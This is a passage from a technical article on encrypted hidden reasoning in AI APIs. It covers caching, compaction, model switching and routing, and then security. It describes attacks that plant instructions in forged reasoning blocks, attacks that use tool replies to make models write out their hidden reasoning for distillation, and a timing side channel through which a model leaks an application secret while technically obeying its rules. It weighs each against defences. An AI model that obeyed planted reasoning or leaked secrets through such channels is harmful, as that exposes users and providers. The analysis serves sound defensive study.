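| Rewriting the system prompt for each request | Keep it fixed and add a system message when something changes | Earlier messages stay in the history and count as input |
| Adding a reminder and deleting it later | Mark the reminder to expire after one turn, but leave it in the history | No tokens after it expires, but the feature is still in beta |
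| Changing the list of tools | List the tools at the start, then offer or withdraw them by message | More planning, and another beta feature |
| Linking to a file that changes | Upload each version and refer to it by its identifier | An upload for every new version |

A developer who can't make these changes yet can ask the API to drop the invalid blocks and continue. The API removes the first block that fails the check and all the reasoning after it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped blocks, but it warns that the model may produce many more output tokens. It recommends the option only as a stopgap.

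OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, also encourages developers to leave earlier text alone, but for the sake of caching. For example, to make the model think harder about one step, a developer can add an item to the conversation instead of changing the setting for the whole request. The guide doesn't mention any rule that would reject an edited history.

Google checks for missing thought signatures even at the lowest thinking setting. A program that deletes all reasoning blocks whenever one causes an error may therefore restore a Claude conversation but break a Gemini one.

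### Why an unchanged history is cheaper

Prompt caching gives developers a reason to avoid editing earlier context even where no security check forbids it. A language model's calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so if one token near the beginning changes, the server can reuse almost none of the calculations from the previous request.

The price difference can be large. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), tokens read from the cache cost only $0.25 per million. For an agent with a history of 200,000 tokens, that makes

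*without the cache: 200,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $2.00 per request*

*with the cache: 200,000 × $0.25 / 1,000,000 = $0.05 per request*

Over 50 requests, the agent's history would cost $2.50 with the cache and $100 without it, ignoring the growth of the history and any charge for writing to the cache. A clock in the system prompt could alone cause that difference. The discount is smaller on other models, with cached input costing a twentieth of the normal price on Sonnet 5.5 and a tenth on most older Claude models.

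Caching also shortens the wait for an answer, because the server otherwise has to process the whole prompt before the model can write its first new token. The benefit lasts only as long as the cache. Anthropic offers lifetimes of five minutes or an hour, and OpenAI's guide gives a setting of 30 minutes.

Dropping reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on, and the model may have to redo it. At Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of new reasoning cost 50 cents, while reading the original tokens from the cache would have cost a quarter of a cent.

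In November, Anthropic introduced a beta feature called message threads, which keeps the conversation on the server so the client only has to send new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it suits an agent that is working better than one waiting for a person.

### Compaction and forks

According to Anthropic, client-side compaction is probably the most common reason developers have to change their programs for preserved thinking. Whether compaction still works depends on what the program keeps.

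The simplest method is to summarise the whole session in one message and start again from there. This passes the check because no old reasoning remains. Anthropic says it performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads, but gives no figures. The model can use only what the summary contains, so it may retry a failed approach that the summary leaves out.

Many programs summarise older turns and keep recent ones word for word. The reasoning blocks in the recent turns then can't be reused, because the model generated them from the original history rather than the summary. The program can remove these blocks and keep the rest of the recent messages, but it shouldn't do so while a tool call is pending, because the model would have to finish the step without the reasoning that led to the call.

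Compacting in the background causes a similar problem. The agent keeps working while another process writes the summary, so the reasoning it produces in the meantime follows the old history. The developer can either drop that reasoning or make the agent wait for the summary. Removing a single turn from the middle of a conversation invalidates all the reasoning after it, and no client-side method avoids this.

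Since September, Anthropic's servers have been able to compact a conversation on request. The client receives a signed summary and sends it in place of the old messages. The client can run the request in the background and keep recent turns after the summary, and the reasoning in those turns can remain valid. This avoids most of the loss, but it makes the developer depend on a beta feature from one provider. A program that works with several providers would still need its own way to compact conversations for the others.

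Forked conversations mostly still work. If a user goes back and rewrites the third message, a chat program normally discards everything after it and asks for a new answer. The remaining reasoning still follows the same text as before, so it passes the check. A strict once-only rule would break such forks, but preserved thinking has no such rule.

Forks are harder when each branch needs different instructions. Suppose a developer wants three agents to continue from the same research, one as a critic, one as a programmer and one as an editor. All three lose the earlier reasoning if the program gives each a new system prompt, but they keep it and can use the same cached prefix if the program adds each role as a message after the fork.

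### Switching models

Cross-model isolation, which stops a model from reading reasoning blocks that certain other models wrote, is the most direct defence against the extraction method that Panfilov's group used. But it makes it harder for developers to use an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for routine work, as they often do.

Anthropic now documents which of its models can read each other's reasoning blocks. The table shows the rules for the newer models on the company's own API.

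| Model that wrote the block | Other models that can read it | Accounts subject to the check for edits | Block limited to its own or linked accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | Yes |
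| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | Yes |

Developers can generally carry reasoning over to a stronger model but not to a weaker one, with some exceptions. For example, Fable 5.1 can't read reasoning blocks from Sonnet 5.5, which came out four weeks later, so a developer who moves a difficult task from Sonnet 5.5 to Fable 5.1 loses the reasoning.

The isolation also has a gap for older models. Haiku 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 4.8, one of the models whose reasoning Panfilov's group recovered. Those blocks therefore stay hidden only if Haiku refuses to repeat them.

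If a model can't read a reasoning block, the API drops the block without charge and the request still succeeds. This can happen even if the developer never chose to switch models. A conversation with Fable 5.1 can move to an older model because of a router, a retry, or a fallback after a safety classifier blocked the request. Anthropic says that model then has to plan again without the missing reasoning.

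A developer can reduce the loss by having the stronger model write its plan as ordinary text before the switch. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token plan costs four cents. The plan won't contain everything in the hidden reasoning, but the user and any other model can read it.

Anthropic advises clients to keep the unreadable blocks when they switch models, because the reasoning becomes available again if the conversation returns to a model that can read them.

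### Spreading requests over accounts

Companies with heavy traffic often spread their requests over several API keys or regions to raise their total rate limit and keep running if one region fails. They may use a gateway such as LiteLLM, a program between the application and the provider that routes each request.

Kankute and colleagues' *Incident Report* explains how this went wrong with OpenAI's reasoning models in February 2026. In its example, LiteLLM sent a first request for GPT-5.1-Codex to a Microsoft Azure deployment in the eastern United States, which returned a response that included a reasoning block. LiteLLM then sent the follow-up to a deployment in western Europe that used another organisation's key, and the API rejected it with the organisation error described earlier.

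Errors became more frequent as companies added deployments. If a router chooses evenly among *N* deployments, each owned by a different organisation, each follow-up has a 1/*N* chance of reaching the right one. The taxi booking described earlier needs two follow-ups, so it would succeed one time in four with two deployments and one time in 25 with five.

LiteLLM could already send all of a user's requests to one deployment, but this limited the user to that deployment's share of the total rate limit. It could also choose the deployment using the identifier of a stored response, but some clients, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, didn't send one.

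The developers fixed this by attaching a label to each reasoning block that names the deployment it came from. When the block comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, removes it and sends the request to that deployment. New conversations can still go to any deployment. The first version missed blocks in streamed responses, which is how Codex receives them, so the errors continued for Codex users until a second fix on 3 March.

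The label has some drawbacks. LiteLLM ignores its own rate limits for these requests because they would fail on any other deployment, so one deployment can become overloaded while others are idle. If the original deployment is unavailable, the published code lets the request go to another one, where the block will probably fail again. Returning to the same deployment does make it more likely that the prompt is still in the cache.

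Poixe, another gateway that ran into the same organisation error, deletes the encrypted reasoning from requests. It acknowledges that agents may then become less consistent and go over their plans repeatedly. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, returns the provider's error to the client instead of repairing or removing invalid Claude blocks. Whether a customer gets that error depends on which provider handles the request.

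For the models with "Yes" in the last column of the table, Anthropic's API drops blocks from the wrong account and continues, which is more lenient than OpenAI's handling in the LiteLLM case. A company can still spread requests over linked accounts. When blocks are dropped, however, a developer may notice only that the agent is slower and more expensive, whereas an error makes the problem obvious.

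The LiteLLM incident is hard to reconcile with Green's replay between accounts three months later. But the two cases involved different models, and the LiteLLM example ran on Azure, so they don't show that OpenAI removed the check in between.

They also don't settle how OpenAI encrypted the blocks. Kankute and colleagues write that each organisation had its own key, whereas *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* infers a single global key. The error message fits a global key better, because a server with the wrong key could not have read an organisation identifier inside the encrypted text. But separate keys remain possible if the identifier was in an unencrypted part of the block. Neither possibility shows how OpenAI's checks have worked since the repairs in August and September.

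Developers had little other information. In the forum thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a user who wanted to alternate between OpenAI, OpenRouter and Azure asked whether the same encrypted reasoning blocks would work with all three. Another posted a sample block for people in other organisations to test, and said nobody had accepted an earlier offer.

### Instructions hidden in someone else's reasoning

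Limits on reusing reasoning disrupt the practice of resuming shared runs more than any other, but developers also benefit most from the limits there. If the session used Fable 5.2, a stranger's account can no longer use its reasoning. Unless the visible messages contain enough of what the model had learned, the new user has to pay for the model to work it out again.

Accepting a stranger's blocks is dangerous because they can contain instructions, as Panfilov and colleagues showed with the planted block described earlier. Developers train models to be suspicious of commands in web pages and files, but a model has less reason to distrust text that appears as its own earlier thinking. Neither a person who reads the session before continuing it nor a filter that searches for suspicious instructions can read the blocks, because they are encrypted.

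This risk exists even if the block contains no secrets and nobody tries to read it. The attacker only needs the provider to decrypt the block and pass it to the victim's model.

A user check stops blocks planted by outsiders, and a check of the preceding conversation can also stop those planted by colleagues. Anthropic says preserved thinking is partly meant to provide this protection, so that reasoning produced under one set of instructions can't be used under another, possibly hostile, set.

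The protection is incomplete for older accounts. According to Anthropic, if such an account uses Fable 5.1 and hasn't opted in, a block that fails the check still reaches the model unchanged. Developers can set the API to report the mismatch. Companies that let employees continue shared sessions would do better to opt in, even if they have no interest in Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation.

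Someone continuing a stranger's session can also remove every reasoning block first. The model then works from the visible messages, which may still contain harmful instructions but can be inspected by people and filters. The session's author can make up for some of the lost reasoning by including a visible note on what the agent tried, what it found and what remains.

A gateway can enforce similar limits for all of a company's applications. It can keep blocks from one model away from another, even if the provider would allow the transfer, and it can reject blocks that it never issued. To recognise its own blocks, the gateway could attach a label to each one:

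*label = MAC(K<sub>gateway</sub>, user ‖ conversation ‖ block)*

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value like the authentication tag described earlier, which nobody can compute without the key. When a block comes back, the gateway gets the user's identity from the login, recalculates the label and rejects the block if the result doesn't match the label attached to it. The gateway can do this without reading the reasoning or storing the blocks. LiteLLM's label can't support this check, because it only identifies a deployment and anyone can write a new one.

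A label tied to the individual user also helps applications that serve many people through one API account. The simplest protection is to keep the conversation history on the application's own server, accept only the new message from the user's browser, and put that message into the request as plain text. Even if a user pastes in a complete reasoning block, the provider will treat it as ordinary text and won't decrypt it. If the application lets the browser send the whole history, the user can insert a reasoning block where the model's own reasoning belongs.

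## Can a model be kept from repeating its own reasoning?

Checks on who sends a reasoning block, and in which conversation, control which blocks reach the model, but not what the model does with them. The client receives the earlier reasoning encrypted, but the model reads it as plain text, as Panfilov and colleagues point out in their summary for Snyk. Encryption therefore can't stop the model from writing it out again.

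A language model can easily copy its own reasoning. If it can use an equation it derived 5,000 tokens earlier, it can also copy that equation and everything around it. A provider couldn't train this ability away without ruining the model for ordinary work such as editing code, which often requires reproducing long passages exactly. But the provider can withhold the reasoning from the model, train or instruct the model not to repeat it, or check the output before it leaves the server.

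### Defences tested on three open models

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several such defences in *EchoCoT* at CISPA, a German information security research centre. Their attack gives the model a tool and uses the tool's replies to press the model to write out its reasoning in further tool calls. The attacker doesn't need an old block, a second account or a weaker model. The attack happens within one turn of a genuine conversation, so neither context binding nor ephemeral reasoning, which the provider deletes only after the turn, would stop it.

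The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2 because these models' reasoning is accessible, so they could compare the recovered text with the original. They counted an attempt as a success if the two texts differed in length by no more than 10% and at least 90% of the original's tokens reappeared in exactly matching passages.

A real attacker can't make that comparison, so they keep the attempt whose length is closest to the number of reasoning tokens the API reports. Some of the defences therefore hide or blur this number. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions on which the attack succeeded.

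| Defence | Attacker | DeepSeek | Qwen | GLM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 66 | 24 | 48 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning removed after the first tool call | Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Defensive system prompt | Standard | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Defensive system prompt | Adapts to the defence | 29 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning-token count hidden | Standard | 25 | 2 | 17 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning-token count hidden | Adapts to the defence | 49 | 5 | 37 | 30.3 |
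| All token counts hidden | Keeps the last attempt | 29 | 0 | 16 | 15.0 |
| All token counts hidden | Keeps the longest attempt | 23 | 0 | 13 | 12.0 |
| All token counts hidden | Keeps the attempt that best covers the summary | 27 | 1 | 13 | 13.7 |
| Count blurred by 0–10% | Unaware of the blurring | 31 | 1 | 19 | 17.0 |
| Count blurred by 10–20% | Unaware of the blurring | 29 | 1 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Count blurred by 20–30% | Unaware of the blurring | 27 | 0 | 12 | 13.0 |

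Removing the reasoning stopped the attack completely. The model could still write a new explanation, but it had no reasoning to copy. Qu and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on what a defence can achieve, because models need their reasoning between tool calls.

The best practical option was the defensive system prompt, with instructions to treat tool outputs as untrusted and not to reveal, reproduce or archive hidden reasoning. Such a prompt adds almost no overhead and doesn't require changes to the API. The provider has to add it, because a distiller would leave it out.

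The mean leak rate of 9.7% against an adapting attacker combines very different results. Qwen and GLM revealed their reasoning on none of the 100 questions, while DeepSeek revealed its reasoning on 29. With so few questions, DeepSeek's true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, and the true rate for Qwen or GLM could be as high as 3%. At 3%, a competitor who sent a million requests would get 30,000 near-verbatim copies of the model's reasoning.

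Qu and colleagues report how much the prompt reduced extraction, but not how it affected ordinary tool use. An agent often has to act on what a tool returns, such as a booking system's request for a passport number. If the prompt makes the agent reject legitimate requests like this, it reduces leaks but makes the product less useful.

Hiding the token counts makes the attacker's job harder but doesn't reduce the model's tendency to copy its reasoning. If the API still reports the total for billing, the attacker can subtract the visible tokens to estimate the number of hidden tokens. The adapting attacker got back to 30.3% this way.

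With all counts hidden, the attacker had to use handwritten instructions instead of automatically optimised ones. In the main experiment, which used 360 questions and left the counts visible, handwritten instructions succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Most of the fall from 46% to 12–15% therefore seems to come from losing the optimisation, although the two sets of questions differed. An attacker who could optimise the instructions on another service that still reported its counts might keep some of that advantage.

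Blurring the counts worked about as well as hiding them, but Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker believed the blurred counts. An attacker who knew about the blurring could ignore the counts and keep the last attempt, a strategy that succeeded 15% of the time when no count was shown.

Even without defences, these models showed little tendency to refuse to repeat their reasoning. Many of the failed attempts produced copies that were too short, and the researchers found no refusals among them. For DeepSeek, success fell to 32% when the reasoning was longer than 16,000 tokens, probably because long texts are harder to copy in full. The success rates without defences therefore mostly measure how well the models copy. Providers that hide their models' reasoning have more reason to train them to refuse, so the success rates for those models might be lower even before the same defences are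 added.

### What the tests on closed models can show

Qu and colleagues also ran the attack on five closed models, using 400 questions for each. They had no original reasoning to compare the recovered text with, so they used the token count reported by the API and, where the provider supplied one, the reasoning summary. Another model split each summary into claims and judged whether the recovered text supported them.

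| Model | Length within 10% of the reported count | Length off by 10–30% | Summary claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.5% | 22.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 32.0% | 29.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 10.8% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 99% |

The last column covers only texts that had a summary and were within 30% of the reported length, which left 95 to 312 texts per model.

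These percentages aren't comparable with the success rates for the open models because, as in Panfilov's study, a matching length doesn't guarantee matching words. On GLM-5.2, for example, instructions optimised only for length produced fewer near-verbatim copies than the handwritten ones (16.4% compared with 20.8%).

The Claude results are especially hard to interpret. Most of the texts differed from the reported length by 10% to 30%, and on average they were too short. The researchers had to count the tokens with a public tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) because Claude's own isn't available. A text that looks too short could therefore be a complete copy, or it could be missing a sixth of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by having the original model count the tokens.

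The 99% agreement with the summary is also weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because a model that solved the same mathematics problem again from scratch would produce a solution supporting many of the same claims. Together, the two measures make it unlikely that the models merely gave short, evasive accounts of their reasoning, but they can't show how often the text was a copy.

### Training the model to refuse

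Providers can use the system prompt to tell a model not to repeat its reasoning each time it runs, or they can try to train it not to do so by default. Panfilov and colleagues note that providers already train their strongest models this way, but often train cheaper ones less thoroughly.

In outline, such training works like other safety training. The developer collects requests for hidden reasoning, some blunt and some disguised, and has the model respond to them. It then rewards responses that decline or give a brief explanation of the result, and penalises those that copy the reasoning. The developer has the original reasoning, so a program can measure the copying. A simple reward would be

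*reward = quality of the output − λ × overlap(output, hidden reasoning)*

where *λ* sets how heavily copying counts against the model. The output has to include tool calls as well as the final answer, because a client can read both. A model trained only on its answers could refuse in the chat and still write its reasoning into a tool call.

The penalty applies to the visible output because the leak occurs there. Penalising the hidden reasoning as well would do little to prevent copying and could make the reasoning harder to monitor. Training makes the model less likely to repeat its old reasoning, but the text stays in its context even when it refuses, so a later attempt could still extract it.

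Qu and colleagues leave this kind of training to future work, so their results can't show whether it would do better than the system prompt's 5%.

The main weakness of training a model to refuse requests for its reasoning is that it may comply with a request that looks different from those in its training. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same weakness in Qwen3-14B, an open model, when it was protected by a defensive system prompt. They used examples to lead the model to treat reasoning as part of its visible answer. They measured the overlap between the visible text and the hidden reasoning with a score from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appeared in both in the same order. Direct requests scored at most 0.13, while the best indirect method scored 0.48.

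An overlap of 0.48 is far from a copy. On the three models Qu and colleagues tested, the method met their standard for near-verbatim recovery on less than 2% of questions. But when Lu and colleagues used the exposed text for distillation, training a small model on it, the average result was 96.7% of what they got by training on the real hidden reasoning. They used open models, so a distiller might get a different result from Claude or GPT. The experiment does show that a defence can prevent nearly all exact copying and still leave a competitor with useful training data.

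Attackers can also try many wordings. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic saw one laboratory test 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. If a model refused 99.9% of them, about 12 would still succeed, and the laboratory could then reuse those 12 tricks on any number of questions.

A developer could penalise output that resembles the hidden reasoning in meaning as well as wording, but many legitimate requests call for such output. A student may want to see each step of a proof, and a programmer may want an agent to record which explanations for a bug it has ruled out. A developer who switches from a stronger model to a cheaper one needs the stronger one to write its plan as ordinary text. A model that refuses these requests is less useful, and its answers are harder to check because the user cannot see the grounds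 for them.

### Filters and false alarms

A provider can use a separate classifier to look for extraction attempts instead of relying on the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes how the company developed such classifiers against other kinds of misuse. A classifier that read both the request and the answer cut successful attacks by more than half when people tried to get around it, but it required 50% more compute.

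Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate and expensive one examines only those that the first one flags. The added cost is

*cost = c<sub>1</sub> + f × c<sub>2</sub>*

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two classifiers and *f* is the share of exchanges that the first one flags. Suppose the first adds 2% to the cost of running the model, the second adds 50%, and the first flags one exchange in twenty. The total is then 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.5%. The first classifier can afford to be overcautious, because a mistake usually costs a second check and not a refusal.

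Anthropic's current anti-distillation classifier also has two stages. The company says it wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, an agent that made 200 legitimate requests would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. But errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a few developers would be flagged constantly while most would never notice the filter.

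Even a filter with a low error rate can flag more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt and the filter caught all of them, it would still flag about ten legitimate requests for every extraction attempt. A provider should therefore look for a pattern over many requests before it bans an account.

The provider must also decide how to handle a flagged request. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged as distillation and that users would be told. But by 11 June the company was apologising for safeguards that had altered responses to suspected distillers without notice, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026). The two accounts may describe different safeguards. Researchers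 objected that they could be evaluating a deliberately weakened model without knowing it, and Anthropic promised to make the switch to Opus visible in these cases too.

An attacker can learn from the visible switch which requests the classifier recognises, but the switch also has an advantage over a refusal. When Panfilov's group tested the models in July, Opus 4.8 couldn't use reasoning blocks from Fable 5. If that restriction also applies to these switches, Opus can't repeat Fable's earlier reasoning however the attacker words the request. For that one request, the switch would then work like the complete removal of reasoning in the CISPA experiment. A customer flagged by mistake also still gets an answer.

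### Anthropic's figures from October

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted on the company's own platform by around 90% to 99%. CNN Chile adds that the amount was too small to measure on some days. The press accounts don't give dates for the periods Anthropic compared.

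As far as those accounts show, no one outside the company has confirmed the reduction either. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figures are Anthropic's own, not the result of an independent audit. External teams did test the filters, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that they and its own staff found. Those tests are useful for checking whether someone can get past the filters, but they don't verify how much distillers extracted before and after.

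Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 1,000 units of reasoning a day, of which Anthropic detected 900. If it now detects 9 and still misses 100, the measured reduction is 99% but the real one is 89%. The gap would grow if distillers switched to methods Anthropic doesn't detect, and a successful filter gives them a reason to switch.

The figure also can't be credited to the classifier alone, because Anthropic introduced several measures within a few months:

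- Anthropic introduced preserved thinking and limited which models can read each other's blocks.
- The two-stage classifier blocks suspected extraction attempts. In October it covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.
- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.
- Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, in areas where it puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

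Some of these measures reinforce each other. Banned distillers used to be able to take all the reasoning blocks they had collected to a new account. Anthropic says this is now harder on the models that tie blocks to an account.

Charging for blocked requests is a weaker deterrent. If Anthropic bills the input at Fable 5.1's normal price of $10 per million tokens, a request with 12,000 tokens of history costs 12 cents, and a test with 12,000 such requests costs $1,440. A laboratory that can train a large model can easily afford that. The charge may annoy innocent customers more, since they would be paying for the filter's mistake.

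Anthropic says its defences led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. This makes it more plausible that the company blocked a great deal of traffic, but doesn't show that it stopped the most capable attackers. Anthropic describes the filter as about as robust as the one against bioweapons, but concedes that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around it.

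Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, found that the safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to an older Claude model and to another company's model. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If Anthropic's account is right, the safeguards protected its strongest model, but Zhipu still got training data from weaker ones.

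A 99% reduction, even if genuine, can leave a lot of data. In February, Anthropic accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One per cent of those would be 160,000 exchanges, 16 times the number of prompts Zhang's group used in the distillation experiment described at the beginning. Not all of the exchanges were attempts to extract reasoning, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. It will also take time to see whether the reduction lasts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, one of the three companies, MiniMax, redirected its campaign within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release.

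### Getting the model to reason in the open

All these defences are designed for an attacker who wants a text that already exists. But in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026), Luo, Ren and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning and had the model write its working into a tool call while it solved the problem. Customers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers used its lowest setting.

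The visible working seems to have served much the same purpose as hidden reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 80 competition mathematics problems.

| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 72.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 | Not available |
| Hidden reasoning, high setting | 86.3 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Working written into a tool call | 85.0 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 |

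Sonnet 5's apparent advantage from visible working is only three problems, so it may be due to chance. The results for programming were similar. Opus 4.8 gained less from visible working on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. It scored 24% without reasoning, 27% with visible working and 33% with hidden reasoning.

Similar scores don't prove that the visible reasoning resembles the hidden reasoning the model would have produced. Luo and colleagues could check this only on open models, where they found substantial overlap in wording. For the closed models, the visible text is best understood as new reasoning that may be about as useful as the hidden reasoning.

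The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because it appeared before the October announcement and neither of its two Claude models was listed as covered by the new classifier. It does raise the question of what Anthropic counts as extracted reasoning. If the company counts only attempts to copy hidden text, a distiller who switched to collecting visible working would no longer be counted but would still get usable data.

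Encryption, context binding and server-side storage can't prevent this, because they protect reasoning that the model has already written in private. Refusal training might not help either, since many honest customers also ask the model to solve problems step by step. A provider could look for accounts that collect such solutions in bulk, but blocking individual requests would mean forbidding the model to show its work.

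However, the reasoning of newer models may be less useful to small competitors. Astra's reasoning was the shortest in the study and skipped many elementary steps. When Luo and colleagues gave it to other models as context, strong models used it with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that was already in the text. They didn't train any models on it, so a weak model might still learn more from training on such terse reasoning than it can use when given it as context.

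## What do token counts, timing and summaries still reveal?

Even if a model never repeats its hidden reasoning, outsiders can learn something about it from its length, how long it took and what it cost. Security researchers call such indirect leaks side channels. Distillers can also learn from the answers and summaries, which providers show on purpose.

### A secret in the length of the reasoning

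In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green tested whether the length of hidden reasoning could reveal a secret. An application's instructions contained the secret and told the model never to reveal it. Green got the model to reason briefly if a bit of the secret was 0 and at length if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, so the model technically obeyed its instructions.

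Green ran ten trials for each of the secret's eight bits. Across the 80 trials, ones produced larger encrypted blocks, higher token counts and longer response times than zeros. Response time matters most because a person with only a chat window can measure it.

Green calls the test "absurd", since he made the model compute a long checksum for every 1. The method is also slow, because at ten requests per bit, a 128-bit key would take 1,280 requests, which an application could notice or limit. But Green recovered application secrets with it. He found no hidden instructions from OpenAI or Anthropic and concluded that their models have none when customers use the API. That may not be true of every model, because Qu and colleagues got o4-mini to output text that matched a publicly reported system prompt for its API.

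Better encryption wouldn't hide the length of the reasoning. AES-GCM produces a ciphertext exactly as long as the original text, and Fernet only rounds the length up to the next 16 bytes, or about four tokens. Context binding doesn't change the length either. Server-side storage removes the encrypted block, but the token count and response time are still visible.

### Padding the blocks

A provider can hide the length of a reasoning block by adding filler before encryption. The server removes the filler after decryption, so the model never reads it and the customer isn't billed for extra tokens.

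The overhead depends on how much the lengths vary. Suppose that out of 100 blocks, 70 contain 500 tokens, 25 contain 4,000 and 5 contain 30,000. At four bytes per token, the blocks are 2, 16 and 120 kilobytes.

| Padding | Block sizes after padding | Total for 100 blocks | What the size reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 16 and 120 KB | 1.14 MB | Almost the exact length |
| Three sizes | 4, 32 and 128 KB | 1.72 MB | Short, medium or long |
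| One size | 128 KB | 12.8 MB | Nothing, up to 128 KB |

Padding the blocks to one of three sizes adds about 50% to their total size, while padding them all to a single size multiplies it by 11. If all the blocks belong to one session, a stateless client has to upload them with every request. Over a 50-megabit connection, the upload takes about two seconds with a single size and a fifth of a second without padding.

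The lower-overhead version of padding doesn't stop an attacker like Green, who only needs to distinguish short blocks from long ones and can make the difference as large as necessary. It does obscure accidental leaks, such as a slightly longer block for a patient with a more complicated record. But padding achieves little if the API reports the exact token count alongside the block.

### Delaying the response

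An application can hide blocks and token counts from its users by not passing them on, but response time is harder to hide.

If the model in the example writes 100 tokens a second, its reasoning takes 5, 40 or 300 seconds, with an average of 28.5 seconds. To make all responses take the same time, the provider would have to hold each one until five minutes had passed, which hardly anyone would accept.

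Random delays are cheaper, but an attacker can average them out. Let *D* be the maximum delay, with every delay between 0 and *D* equally likely, and let *d* be the difference in time between a 0 and a 1. An attacker who knows the usual response times needs about

*n = 3 × (D / d)²*

requests to read one bit with 99.9% reliability. With a difference of 20 seconds and delays of up to a minute, that is 27 requests per bit, and 3,456 for a 128-bit key. Meanwhile, every honest user waits an extra 30 seconds on average, and an agent that makes 100 requests in a row loses 50 minutes. If the attacker can stretch the difference to 295 seconds, a single request is enough despite the delays.

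Developers can limit that difference by capping the length of the reasoning. A cap of 2,000 tokens would keep the difference below 20 seconds in this example, but the model would do worse on hard problems.

### Refusing before the reasoning starts

Green suggests that models may have to apply their rules before they reason about a request. If a model refuses immediately, the secret can't affect how long it thinks. But he notes that deciding whether a request breaks the rules often requires reasoning.

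A separate classifier could make the decision, as in Anthropic's filters against distillation. It should see only the request, because its response time might depend on the secret if it saw that too. It could block crude attempts, but it couldn't block every request whose reasoning depends on private data. For example, a bank's assistant has to look at a customer's account to answer questions about it, and a complicated account takes longer.

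Keeping the secret out of the model's context is safer. If an application needs to check a password, for example, an ordinary program can compare it with the stored one and tell the model only whether they match. The model's reasoning then can't depend on the password's individual bits. This adds almost no overhead, but it works only for data the model doesn't need to read.

### Token counts and the customer's bill

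Providers have a different reason to hide token counts from their own customers. A distiller can use the count to check whether a recovered text is complete, as Panfilov and colleagues did. In Qu's tests, hiding or blurring the count made extraction harder but did not stop it.

But customers pay for reasoning tokens. At Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning cost 2.5 cents and 30,000 cost $1.50, even if the answers look equally long. Without the count, a customer can't tell which requests are expensive or notice that a faulty program is making the model generate too much reasoning.

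A flat price per request would remove the need for a token count. In the example with 100 blocks, the average is 2,850 tokens, so the provider would have to charge about 14 cents per request for reasoning. Customers with easy questions would pay almost six times as much as now, while those with hard questions would pay less than a tenth of what they do now and so have a strong incentive to send more.

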